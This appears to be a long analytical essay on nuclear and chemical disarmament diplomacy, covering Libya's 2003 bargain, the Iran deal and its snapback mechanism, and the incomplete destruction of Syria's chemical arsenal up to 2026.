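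American intelligence had estimated that Libya had 100 tonnes of chemical agent, but it had under 25. The agent was stored in plastic jugs, many of them leaking, in bunkers secured by little more than padlocks. Libya also had 3,563 empty aerial bombs designed to carry the agent, but had told the experts about only 1,500 of them in October 2003. In February 2004 officials took the team to a ranch known as the "turkey farm", where more than 2,800 bombs were stored, and later revealed another 742 in a garage belonging to Matuq. The officials explained that in October they had not yet believed Qaddafi would go through with disarmament.

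Libyan workers began crushing the bombs with bulldozers in February. The OPCW asked them to stop until its inspectors arrived, and the inspectors watched them destroy the rest between 27 February and 3 March. By 19 March the inspectors had inventoried the remaining chemical weapons and equipment. Libya had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 5 February, so it had to destroy the mustard agent as well.

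Destroying the chemical agent took much longer. The United States offered $45 million towards an incinerator, and a company in Ohio was already testing it when Libya pulled out of the contract in June 2007. Libya blamed the terms, but one American official thought Qaddafi was annoyed that North Korea had just got a better deal. Libya had destroyed only about half of the agent when a heating unit failed in early February 2011, and the uprising that began about a week later prevented a restart.

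The IAEA had inspected Libya's declared reactor for two decades without uncovering the secret programme. After the announcement, the agency began to reconstruct the programme's history. Libya had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate between 1978 and 1981, for example, but declared only 1,000. In March 2004 Libya signed an agreement giving the agency wider inspection rights. By September 2008 the IAEA had no outstanding questions and returned to routine inspections.

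Libya's last highly enriched uranium was in used fuel from its research reactor, and Russia had agreed to take the fuel back. In November 2009 Libya refused at the last moment to let the aircraft leave with it, and about five kilograms of the uranium sat in casks under light guard for a month. In American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks later published, Saif complained that Libya was not getting what the United States had promised. Libya may have held the fuel back because it had little else left to bargain with. It let the fuel go in December.

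### What Libya received

Libya's benefits came in steps, and the Americans matched the steps of 2004 to progress in removing the weapons:

| Date | Benefit |
|---|---|
| April 1999 | The UN suspends its sanctions |
| September 2003 | The UN ends its sanctions |
| February 2004 | The United States lets its citizens travel to Libya and reopens a diplomatic office there |
| April 2004 | The United States begins easing its economic sanctions |
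| September 2004 | The United States lifts most of its remaining sanctions |
| May 2006 | The United States restores full diplomatic relations |
| June 2006 | The United States takes Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism |
| October 2007 | Libya wins a seat on the Security Council |

Most of these benefits arrived promptly compared with the reactors promised to North Korea. Removal from the terrorism list took the longest. Libya was partly to blame for that delay, because in 2004 American officials disclosed evidence that its government had plotted to assassinate the Saudi crown prince.

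Even so, many of the officials whom Braut-Hegghammer met in 2005 and 2006 already regretted the bargain. They felt cheated and humiliated. The end of sanctions had not revived the wider economy, and American claims that Qaddafi had been scared into disarming embarrassed them. They had also wanted a security guarantee, which the United States never gave. Britain came closer in June 2006, when it signed a joint letter with Libya promising that neither country would use force against the other's territory or political independence.

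### The overthrow of Qaddafi

An uprising against Qaddafi began in February 2011. He sent his army against it, and in March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. American, British and French aircraft attacked his forces, and NATO soon took over the campaign. Rebels captured and killed him in October.

President Barack Obama and his advisers hardly discussed the bargain of 2003 when they decided to intervene. Pauly compared several of their memoirs and found that only three mention nuclear proliferation. Obama recalled that "a few younger staffers" worried that countries like Iran might conclude they needed nuclear weapons. The discussion then moved to the danger of a massacre and support for democracy in the region.

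Pauly considers the intervention a broken promise by both countries. Whether the United States broke a promise is debatable, since Bush and Blair had offered better relations in return for disarmament, and nobody had promised to protect Qaddafi from his own people. William Burns, one of the American negotiators, wrote that Qaddafi had kept his side of the deal on terrorism and nuclear weapons. According to Saif, one of his father's hardest considerations in 2003 had been the risk that Western powers would one day back a popular uprising. A leader weighing a similar offer will probably care more about what happened to Qaddafi than about exactly what the promise covered.

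Qaddafi had not fully kept his side of the deal. After his fall, the new government reported chemical weapons that he had never declared, including several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent. OPCW inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012. Foreign experts had believed that Libya could deliver the agent only by aerial bomb. They had far better access than the inspectors in Iraq, but still missed the shells for almost eight years. The quantity was small. Libya finished destroying its mustard agent in early 2014 with foreign help.

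In March 2011, while the bombing of Libya was still going on, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the nuclear bargain with Libya had been a way of disarming the country before invading it. In a speech the same month, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Qaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West. North Korean officials later cited Saddam and Qaddafi to justify building weapons faster.

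Such statements are easy to make and do not show that Libya's example changed either country's plans. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, when Qaddafi was still being rewarded for giving up his programme. Keeping the programme probably would not have saved him, because Libya would have needed to finish a bomb by 2011, and little in its record suggests that it could have.

Iran's leaders knew what had happened to Qaddafi, but they still made a nuclear deal in 2015, four years after Khamenei's speech. Unlike Libya, Iran kept its enrichment programme and accepted limits on it.

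## 2006 to 2017: the major powers act together on Iran and Syria

Two close allies handled Libya's disarmament on their own. But Iran and Syria both had protectors in the Security Council, so the United States could not get UN action against either without Russia and China. From 2006 to 2015, the permanent members often acted together. Political scientists call this a concert of major powers, a working agreement among the states that could otherwise block or undermine enforcement.

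### Six governments and Iran's enrichment

In August 2002, an exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The NPT does not forbid enrichment under inspection, and Iran insisted on its right to continue. Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran from 2003 to 2005. Pauly thinks these talks failed partly because the United States stayed out of them. George W. Bush wanted Iran to have no enrichment, so Iran had no reason to think that a deal with the Europeans would restrain him. Iran rejected the Europeans' last offer in August 2005 and restarted its nuclear work.

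On 4 February 2006 the IAEA's Board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council. That summer the United States, Russia and China joined the Europeans in offering Iran benefits if it suspended enrichment. Diplomats called the group the P5+1, for the five permanent members and Germany.

The six wanted different things. Bush wanted to end enrichment in Iran altogether, while the Europeans wanted to avoid another war like the one in Iraq. Russia sold weapons to Iran and was building the country's first nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and China bought Iranian oil. Neither Russia nor China wanted Iran to have a bomb, but they didn't want the United States to attack Iran either. By joining the group, they could keep the sanctions mild and the dispute in the Security Council, where they had vetoes.

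The Council passed six resolutions in four years:

| Resolution | Date | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1696 | July 2006 | Demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and threatened sanctions |
| 1737 | December 2006 | Banned nuclear and missile trade with Iran and froze some assets |
| 1747 | March 2007 | Banned Iranian arms exports and froze more assets |
| 1803 | March 2008 | Added travel bans and called for inspections of suspicious cargo |
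| 1835 | September 2008 | Repeated the earlier demands, a month after Russia's war with Georgia |
| 1929 | June 2010 | Banned sales of most heavy weapons to Iran and restricted its banks and shipping |

Russia and China refused to support anything the United States could treat as permission for war. The sanctions resolutions therefore cited Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions but not force. The two governments also prevented a ban on Iran's oil and gas exports, and the first set of sanctions exempted reactors like the one at Bushehr.

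The six agreed on what Iran should stop doing, but not on what to promise it. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in 2006 that the group should be ready to give Iran security guarantees. The White House answered the same day that it was not considering such guarantees.

Barack Obama dropped the demand that Iran suspend enrichment before talks began. In 2009 the group proposed that Iran send much of its enriched uranium to Russia and get fuel for a research reactor in return. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was interested but backed out when critics at home called him weak. That September the world learned that Iran had a second enrichment plant, Fordow, under a mountain. Pauly says the discovery helped the United States rally the Council behind tougher sanctions, and the failed offer probably helped too, because it made it harder to blame the Americans for refusing to talk.

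Resolution 1929 passed with twelve votes. Brazil and Turkey, which had just negotiated their own fuel swap with Iran, voted against it, and Lebanon abstained. Russia had benefited a few weeks earlier, when the United States lifted its sanctions on Russia's state arms exporter. The resolution did not clearly ban the air-defence missiles that Russia had agreed to sell Iran, but Moscow cancelled the sale in September anyway.

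The resolution included a sentence noting a possible link between Iran's oil revenue and its nuclear programme, which turned out to matter more than most of the bans. According to Pauly, it allowed the European Union to impose an oil embargo in 2012. Russia and China had kept oil sanctions out of the UN text but had left other governments a way to impose them. China objected to American sanctions on banks that handled payments for Iranian oil, but it bought less of the oil, and the United States exempted Chinese banks.

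Iran's crude oil exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013, and its economy shrank by 9 percent from 2012 to 2014. Mismanagement caused some of this. During his presidential campaign, Hassan Rouhani said, "It's good to have centrifuges running, provided people's lives and sustenance are also spinning." He won the election in June 2013.

American and Iranian officials had been meeting secretly in Oman since the summer of 2012. In August 2013 the Americans offered to consider a small enrichment programme under close inspection. This led to the interim deal that the P5+1 and Iran announced in November. Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5 percent, to dilute its 20 percent material and to install no new centrifuges. In return it got access to $7 billion of its frozen money. The negotiators extended their deadline twice, agreed on an outline in the spring of 2015, and finished the Joint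 Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in Vienna on 14 July.

Pauly attributes the deal to severe pressure combined with better assurances, and notes that Obama's friendlier approach had achieved little before the harshest sanctions began. Iran may instead have given way because the United States accepted enrichment. Pauly replies that the P5+1 had already hinted in June 2006 that Iran might eventually be allowed to enrich. But the 2006 offer required Iran to suspend enrichment first, and a hint from Bush's government was worth less than a direct offer from Obama's. The heavy sanctions and the new offer came within about a year of each other, so it is hard to say which did more.

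Russia stayed in the talks even after it annexed Crimea in March 2014 and the Western members of the group imposed sanctions on it. It had its own reasons to want a deal. The JCPOA gave Russia work at Fordow and China a part in redesigning Iran's reactor at Arak, and both could trade more freely with Iran once the UN sanctions ended. The deal also allowed Iran to enrich uranium, which both governments had accepted long before Washington did. In the debate recorded in the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation* (2015), China's ambassador said the deal would not last unless every side gained from it.

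Russia and China wanted the arms embargo on Iran to end at once, but the Americans refused. The negotiators settled on keeping restrictions on conventional weapons for up to five more years and on ballistic missile technology for up to eight.

### How snapback worked

The United States would not lift the UN sanctions if Russia or China could later veto their return. The negotiators' answer was snapback, a procedure that restored the sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The Council put it into Resolution 2231, which it passed unanimously on 20 July 2015. It had four steps:

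1. A party to the deal that thought Iran was breaking it took the complaint to a joint commission of all the parties. They had about five weeks to settle it.
2. If they failed, the complaining state could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". This started a 30-day clock.
3. The Council then had to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
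4. If no such resolution passed within the 30 days, all six earlier resolutions came back into force.

If Britain complained and the other fourteen members of the Council all thought Iran was innocent, they could vote to keep the sanctions lifted, but Britain could veto their resolution and the sanctions would return. Under the Council's normal rules, Britain would have needed nine votes and no veto to impose the same sanctions.

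Russia and China therefore gave up the power to protect Iran in exchange for a time limit on the arrangement. United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) notes that the resolution's provisions would expire after ten years, when the Council would also drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda.

Snapback made the threat of sanctions highly credible, but it weakened the promise of relief. The complaining state did not have to prove anything to the rest of the Council, and a minor violation could bring back the same sanctions as a serious one. Resolution 2231 protected contracts that companies had already signed, but a company considering a ten-year investment still had to account for the risk that sanctions would return. Iran had no equivalent way to penalize the United States for breaking its promises. It could only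 restore the UN sanctions on itself or stop complying, and it wrote into the deal that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop.

The mechanism worked as its designers intended. In September 2025, Russia and China tried to delay the return of sanctions by six months, but the Council rejected their draft, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025).

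### Ghouta and the threat to bomb Syria

Syria's civil war began in 2011, and Russia and China vetoed three resolutions on it in the first year and a half. In August 2012 Obama warned that President Bashar al-Assad would cross a "red line" if he used chemical weapons. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, an opposition-held area near Damascus, and killed more than 1,400 people by the American count. UN investigators confirmed the sarin but had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets. The United States, Britain and France blamed Assad's army, and Russia suggested that rebels were responsible.

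Obama prepared to strike Syria with missiles. On 29 August 2013 the British parliament voted against taking part, and two days later Obama asked Congress for its approval, which he seemed unlikely to get. In early September he and Vladimir Putin discussed international control of Syria's chemical weapons. On 9 September a reporter asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Assad could do anything to prevent an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but was not about to. Within hours Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly proposed putting the weapons under international control, and Syria's foreign minister, who was in Moscow, welcomed the idea.

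Kerry and Lavrov met in Geneva and agreed on a framework on 14 September. The framework, reproduced in Churkin and Power's *Letter dated 19 September 2013 from the Permanent Representatives* (2013), gave Syria a week to list its weapons and required all of them to be gone by the middle of 2014. The Americans and Russians had also agreed on an estimate of the stockpile, which had been a sticking point, according to the Associated Press' *US-Russia deal* (2013). Syria therefore knew that its main enemy and its main ally would both check its declaration against the same figures.

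Obama's and Putin's interests overlapped only in part. Obama wanted to stop further chemical attacks without starting a war that few Americans supported. Putin wanted to prevent American strikes, keep Assad in power and return the matter to the Security Council. Both worried that jihadist groups might capture the weapons.

### What Resolution 2118 ordered

The Security Council passed Resolution 2118 unanimously on 27 September, a few hours after the OPCW's Executive Council approved the detailed schedule. The United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (2013) prints both texts. The resolution forbade Syria to use, make, keep or transfer chemical weapons. Syria had to admit inspectors to "any and all sites" and let them interview anyone they considered important. The OPCW's schedule required inspections to begin by 1 October and gave Syria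 until 1 November to destroy its production equipment.

These orders were binding, but the Council's members disagreed about what would happen if Syria disobeyed. In paragraph 21 the Council "decides" "to impose measures under Chapter VII" of the UN Charter, which lets it order sanctions or authorise force, if Syria does not comply or if anyone in Syria carries out a chemical attack.

This was a statement of what the Council meant to do later, not an automatic penalty. The paragraph did not name a measure, set a deadline or specify who would decide that Syria had violated the resolution. To punish Syria, the Council would need to pass another resolution, which Russia could veto. The UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2013) records that Kerry said that evening that the Council would impose measures if Syria failed to comply. Lavrov said that the resolution did not fall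 under Chapter VII and allowed no automatic coercion, and that any violation would have to be "100 per cent proved".

Lavrov's reading was correct, and Kerry must have known it. He accepted the wording because the alternative was probably no resolution. Paragraph 21 let a veto block any punishment of Syria, whereas under snapback a veto would bring back the sanctions on Iran. The negotiators could not have used snapback for Syria, because there were no suspended UN sanctions to restore. They would have had to agree on a punishment in advance, and Russia was not willing to do that.

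The resolution also did little to hold anyone accountable for the Ghouta attack. It expressed a "strong conviction" that the people responsible for using chemical weapons should face justice, but set up no court to try them. France, Luxembourg and Australia had said the attackers should be held to account, and Luxembourg and Australia called for the International Criminal Court to take the case.

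### Why Assad agreed

On the day of the framework, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association argued in *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* that the threat of strikes had turned the weapons into a liability, and that Assad had little choice once Russia supported the plan. The timing supports his point about the threat. Russia had been Assad's ally throughout the war, and reports of smaller chemical attacks earlier in 2013 had not led him to give anything up. The main change after Ghouta was that American warships were ready to fire.

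But the threat was not very strong. Britain had dropped out, Congress was reluctant, and Kerry had promised that the attack would be "unbelievably small". Assad might well have survived it, but he could not be sure, and even a limited attack might have helped the rebels or led to a larger one.

Assad told Russian television on 12 September that he was giving up the weapons because Moscow had asked, and not because of American threats. He had an obvious reason to say so, and in the same interview he said that the United States would have to stop threatening Syria for the plan to work. Russia did have influence, since it supplied him with arms and protected him in the Council. But it had shown little interest in disarming him until the Americans were about to attack.

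Assad also gained a lot from the agreement. His army could keep fighting with conventional weapons, and the United States now needed his officials to guard the chemical stocks and drive them to the coast. Syria had built its arsenal mainly to deter Israel, and sarin was of limited use against rebels if each large attack risked American intervention. He also did not give up everything, as inspectors later found.

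The American threat probably influenced Russia first, and Russia then persuaded Assad. Moscow, unlike Washington, could credibly assure him that he would not be bombed if he signed. Assad's own interests best explain why he gave up so much of the arsenal but hid part of it. This account is partly guesswork, because no known records show how he decided. The government that replaced him in December 2024 has given the OPCW many thousands of pages of documents on the weapons programme, but they may not explain why he agreed to end it.

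### Where the cooperation stopped

The United States and Russia cooperated well on removing Syria's chemical weapons. The operation dealt with 1,308 tonnes of chemical agents (Kimball 2026, *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*). Meanwhile, helicopters began dropping chlorine on opposition areas in spring 2014. Syria did not have to give up its chlorine, which has many civilian uses, but using it as a weapon violated the Chemical Weapons Convention and Resolution 2118.

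For a while the Council still responded together. In August 2015, less than three weeks after its vote on Iran, it unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. By October 2016 the investigators had blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State for one attack with mustard agent.

Paragraph 21 described this situation. In February 2017 Britain, France and the United States proposed sanctions on Syrians and companies linked to the attacks. Nine of the Council's fifteen members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution.

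On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Three days later, without asking the Council first, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it said the attack had come from. Russia then vetoed a resolution that condemned the attack and demanded that Syria cooperate with investigators.

The investigators' mandate was due to end in November. Russia vetoed an extension on 24 October, two days before the investigators reported that Syria's government was responsible for Khan Shaykhun. It vetoed a second extension on 16 November and a 30-day one proposed by Japan the next day, and the investigation closed.

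Russia complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and could not rule out tampering with the samples. This was a fair criticism of some of the evidence, but the investigators also found that the sarin had most likely been made with a chemical from Syria's own stockpile, which is harder to dismiss. Russia could have demanded a visit as a condition of renewing the investigators' mandate. In its own draft resolution, Russia did ask for better methods, but the draft would also have set aside the finding against Syria until the investigators had repeated their work.

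In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation name attackers itself, and Russia has disputed that power ever since, including on 3 September 2026. By then Assad had been out of office for almost two years, and inspectors had just watched workers destroy some of the bombs he had hidden. According to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), the Russian speaker, whom The National identified as Vasily Nebenzya, accused the OPCW's staff of dragging out the Syrian case for more than ten years to put pressure on Assad's government. He said they were still looking for hidden weapons mainly to accuse that government of crimes. He also pointed out that armed groups had held much of Syria during the war, and that the Islamic State had used chemical weapons too.

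The last point is true, and the joint investigators said so in 2016. But it does not explain the recent discoveries very well. Syria's new government, which Nebenzya praised for its cooperation, has declared the weapons as remains of Assad's programme.

Nebenzya also objected that an October 2025 OPCW decision to speed up the destruction of any weapons found in Syria set a dangerous precedent. In 2013 Russia had helped write special rules for destroying Syria's weapons quickly, which the OPCW said at the time would set no precedent.

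## 2013 to 2026: Syria's declared chemical weapons and the ones it hid

In October 2013 Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and some 1,230 empty munitions. Most of the chemicals were ingredients, but about 20 tonnes were mustard agent that was ready to use. Syria stored its sarin as separate components and mixed them shortly before an attack. The largest item declared was 581 tonnes of DF, the main component of sarin. Syria first listed 23 sites, and the OPCW now counts 26 that Assad's government declared.

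Resolution 2118 and the OPCW's schedule required Syria to eliminate its entire chemical arsenal by the middle of 2014. Nobody had tried to remove a chemical arsenal from a country during a civil war before.

### Getting the chemicals out

Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October 2013. They started with the equipment for making chemical agents and filling weapons, because without it Syria could not add to its stock. Within days Syrian workers were cutting up machinery and bomb casings while the inspectors watched. The workers had disabled all the declared equipment by 31 October, one day before the deadline. One site near Aleppo was too dangerous for the inspectors to visit, so Syrian staff filmed it with sealed cameras that also recorded location, and the inspectors checked the footage.

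The chemicals were harder to deal with, because destroying them in Syria would have meant building a plant in a war zone. On 15 November the OPCW therefore decided to send nearly all of them abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to transfer chemical weapons to anyone, but Resolution 2118 had made an exception for Syria's. No country would take the most dangerous ones. Albania, which had destroyed a small stockpile of its own, refused after street protests. The United States offered to neutralise these chemicals at sea.

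Syrian soldiers packed the chemicals and drove them to the port of Latakia. The United States supplied containers and tracking devices, and Russia supplied armoured trucks. Danish and Norwegian cargo ships collected the loads, and warships from several countries, including Russia and China, escorted them.

The Cape Ray, an American cargo ship, carried two mobile units that broke down chemical agents by mixing them with water and other chemicals in a heated tank. On 2 July 2014 the ship took on 78 containers of Syrian chemicals at the Italian port of Gioia Tauro and sailed into international waters in the Mediterranean. By 18 August its crew had neutralised about 600 tonnes of mustard agent and DF, an ingredient of sarin. This left a much larger volume of less dangerous liquid waste, which went to plants in Finland and Germany. Commercial plants in the United States, Britain and Finland destroyed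 most of the other chemicals. A plant in Texas destroyed the last of them, some cylinders of hydrogen fluoride.

| Step | Planned date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Disable production and filling equipment | 1 November 2013 | 31 October 2013 |
| Ship the most dangerous chemicals abroad | 31 December 2013 | 23 June 2014 |
| Ship the other chemicals abroad | 5 February 2014 | 23 June 2014 |
| Destroy the production buildings | 15 March 2014 | 2018 |
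| Destroy all the chemicals | 30 June 2014 | January 2016 |

Some of the delay was unavoidable. The trucks had to use roads near the fighting, winter storms closed some of them, and equipment arrived late. Only two small loads had left Latakia by 5 February. Syria said it needed armoured covers for the containers and devices to jam roadside bombs, and American officials accused it of bargaining. After the Security Council and OPCW members complained, Syria agreed to finish by 27 April, and by then it had shipped about 92 percent of the total. The sudden progress suggests that Syria could have moved faster earlier. The last 100 tonnes or so were at a site near Damascus that the army said it could not safely reach until June.

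The production buildings took longer because Syria wanted to seal some of its hangars and tunnels instead of destroying them. The argument lasted most of 2014 and ended in a compromise. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Assad's government declared, and all the chemicals removed from Syria in 2014 have been destroyed.

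The convention makes the owner of chemical weapons pay for destroying them, but Syria said it could not afford to. Other governments paid more than 48 million euros into a trust fund in 2013 and 2014, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026). The full cost was much higher, because the United States also paid for the Cape Ray, and other governments provided ships, escorts and some of the treatment.

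### How the declaration came apart

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to review Syria's declaration with the officials who had written it. The team expected to fill gaps, because few governments get such a list right the first time. That year Syria added several facilities it had left out, including one for making the poison ricin.

But the samples kept contradicting the new versions too. Inspectors found traces of nerve agents at research sites where Syria had declared no such work. Syria said one plant had never produced anything, but the team concluded from its evidence that workers there had made nerve agent or filled weapons with it. In September 2020 inspectors sampled some large storage containers and found an undiluted chemical warfare agent that Syria had not explained. They also interviewed people from the programme, whose accounts did not always match the documents.

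Syria also could not prove its claim that it had converted about 2,000 chemical bombs into conventional ones and then used or destroyed them. Missing paperwork alone did not prove that Syria had a stockpile, because Iraq had also been unable to account for all its weapons and turned out to have no stockpile.

Syria changed its declaration 20 times under Assad without satisfying the OPCW, according to Mishra's *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile*. The OPCW's list of outstanding issues grew to 26. By June 2025 the OPCW had resolved seven of them, and the other 19 included possible undeclared agents and munitions in large quantities. Formal consultations stopped for more than two years after Syria refused a visa to the OPCW team's lead expert in 2021. In February 2025 the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, called the whole period "eleven years of obstruction"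 (quoted in Global Issues' *Syria*, 2025).

### The attacks as evidence

The chlorine attacks that began in 2014 provided little evidence of whether Syria's declaration was complete, because Syria could legally keep chlorine. But it had declared that it had given up all its sarin ingredients and the equipment for making more. If its air force dropped sarin in 2017, it had either kept some ingredients or produced new ones.

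OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017, a few days before the attack on Khan Shaykhun, and a chlorine cylinder on 25 March. They later attributed chlorine attacks at Saraqib and Douma in 2018 to Assad's forces. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* counts six attacks that the investigators have blamed on the government and one that they blamed on the Islamic State.

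The sixth shows how slowly such cases moved. On 1 October 2016 a helicopter dropped at least one yellow cylinder on a cave system near Kafr Zeita. The team began investigating in March 2024 and published its finding in January 2026, more than a year after Assad had fled. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court requires.

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities that had produced and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare all the chemical weapons it still possessed, and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the member states voted 87 to 15 to suspend its right to vote and to sit on the Executive Council.

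The OPCW had never imposed this penalty on a member before (AP, 2026). It was close to the strongest penalty the organisation could impose on its own, since sanctions needed the Security Council and Russia would have vetoed them. Assad was fighting for his survival and already under American and European sanctions, so losing Syria's vote in The Hague probably didn't matter much to him. He had still not met any of the three demands when he fell.

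### Why the inspectors could not find the weapons

The inspectors knew for years that Syria's declaration was wrong. A laboratory can detect traces of a nerve agent, or of the compounds it breaks down into, long after a room has been emptied. If Syria declared that nobody handled nerve agent in that room, the traces contradict the declaration, but they don't show how much agent was there or where it went.

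In South Africa, inspectors could check the declaration against the enrichment plant's operating logs. Syria provided few original records, so inspectors could not reliably calculate how much agent its plants had made or how many bombs the army had filled. They could list contradictions and ask Syria to explain them, but Syria could respond by amending its declaration again.

The inspectors had the right to enter any site, but they needed someone to tell them which ones to search. Assad's government controlled their visas and escorts, and it had fought in or bombed much of the country they needed to search. The convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a place that another member has not declared. No government demanded one in Syria. A failed search would have embarrassed whoever asked for it, and Syria could have emptied a suspected store before inspectors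 arrived.

A few dozen bombs also fit into one building. OPCW inspectors have since interviewed former experts from the programme, whose accounts support the earlier conclusion that Assad's government did not declare everything. The experts knew far more than soil samples could reveal, but while Assad ruled they would have risked their lives by talking.

### What changed when Assad fell

Assad fled in December 2024. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites within days, and that its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, said the aim was to keep the weapons from "radicals". The strikes may have destroyed some chemical agent and munitions, but they probably also destroyed evidence of what the sites had held.

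President Ahmed al-Sharaa's new government invited Arias to Damascus in February 2025, and OPCW teams began visiting sites the next month. They now had information about more than 100 suspected locations in addition to the 26 that Assad had declared. By January 2026 they had visited 19 locations, only four of which Assad had declared, according to UN News' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction*.

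In August 2025, inspectors sampled some decaying buried barrels and found a chemical warfare agent. More samples in January 2026 contained a second one. The OPCW has not named either agent in its monthly reports. Also in January, 75 undeclared cylinders were found to be missing from a site near Aleppo that Syria had reported to the inspectors. The Syrian army opened an investigation but had not reached a final conclusion by May.

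The inspectors had to leave in March because of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February. They returned in the spring and spent May searching undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast with Syrian teams that had been looking for months.

The OPCW reported that they found "dozens" of bombs and rockets there, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The Declaration Assessment Team had never been able to find these. Syria's representative in The Hague, Mohamad Katoub, said there were more than 70 munitions, as well as ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing and storing it, according to The Straits Times' *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered, Syrian official says*. Fenix Insight gives Syria's breakdown as 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, 79 in total.

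The bombs matched the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the rockets matched those fired at Ghouta in 2013, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. The searchers also found hexamine, an additive in Syria's recipe for sarin. UN and OPCW investigators had earlier used it to link sarin attacks to the government's stock.

Abdulghany, who runs the Syrian Network for Human Rights, says the OPCW's finds confirmed that the 2013 declaration was a "deliberate fraud". The OPCW itself reported only that it had found undeclared weapons and was still analysing some of the material. Still, his conclusion is hard to avoid. An army can lose track of a few bombs in a civil war, but the air force was using this type in 2017, so some of its officers must have known where to get them. At the Security Council in June, Russia's delegate objected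 to how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Britain called the finds proof that Assad had tried to deceive other governments, and France said they were only beginning to reveal what he had hidden.

In June Syria's government amended the declaration it had inherited. It added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and storage sites at Al-Qutayfah and Homs, according to Arab News. In July the Executive Council approved arrangements for inspecting the two storage sites and a plan for destroying empty munitions at Al-Qutayfah. It restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July.

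Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after it had met all three demands from 2020. In late May it had still completed none of them. But in November 2025 the member states had allowed the Executive Council to restore the rights earlier, "taking into account any progress made". This was sensible, because the new government had inherited the offence, and a reward it could earn only by finding every hidden shell would have given it little encouragement.

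In August inspectors confirmed that 42 aerial bombs had been destroyed, the first verified destruction of chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. The bombs made up a little over half of the 79 munitions that Syria counted in May. Syria's UN ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi, told the Security Council in September that Israeli attacks had at times stopped the work completely and led to cancelled inspections.

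The search was still producing results in the autumn. Arab News reported that Syria had given the OPCW more than 100,000 documents by October, when Foreign Minister Asaad al-Shaibani listed landmines, damaged sites and missing records among the remaining obstacles. Eighteen suspects were in custody, including senior officers. In early November an OPCW team identified what it believes is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons. Sabrina Dallafior, who had succeeded Arias, announced this on 24 November (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

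A day earlier, the Syrian minister Raed al-Saleh had told the same conference that Syria had destroyed a first "chemical missile" under OPCW supervision, according to *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026). In Ibrahim's account of the speech, Dallafior mentions only the 42 bombs. Al-Saleh may have meant one of them.

### How Syria does on the four tests

Syria passes the test of removal, though the work finished late. The declared chemicals and production plants no longer exist, and inspectors checked their destruction step by step. The chemicals were destroyed a year and a half late and the production buildings about four years late. But Syria was at war, and the United States and Russia were many years late in destroying their own chemical stockpiles.

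It clearly fails on completeness, and nobody yet knows by how much. The finds of May 2026 are small compared with the 1,300 tonnes Syria declared, but inspectors had visited only a fraction of the suspected sites by then, and nobody has accounted for the 2,000 bombs that Syria said it had converted. Katoub told Flatoff's magazine that he doubts Syria will ever have a fully accurate declaration. South Africa, which had much better records, needed 19 years to get a clean verdict on its nuclear material.

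As far as anyone can tell, Syria never rebuilt a stockpile close to the size of the old one. But it had also promised to stop using chemical weapons, and it broke that promise within about six months of joining the convention.

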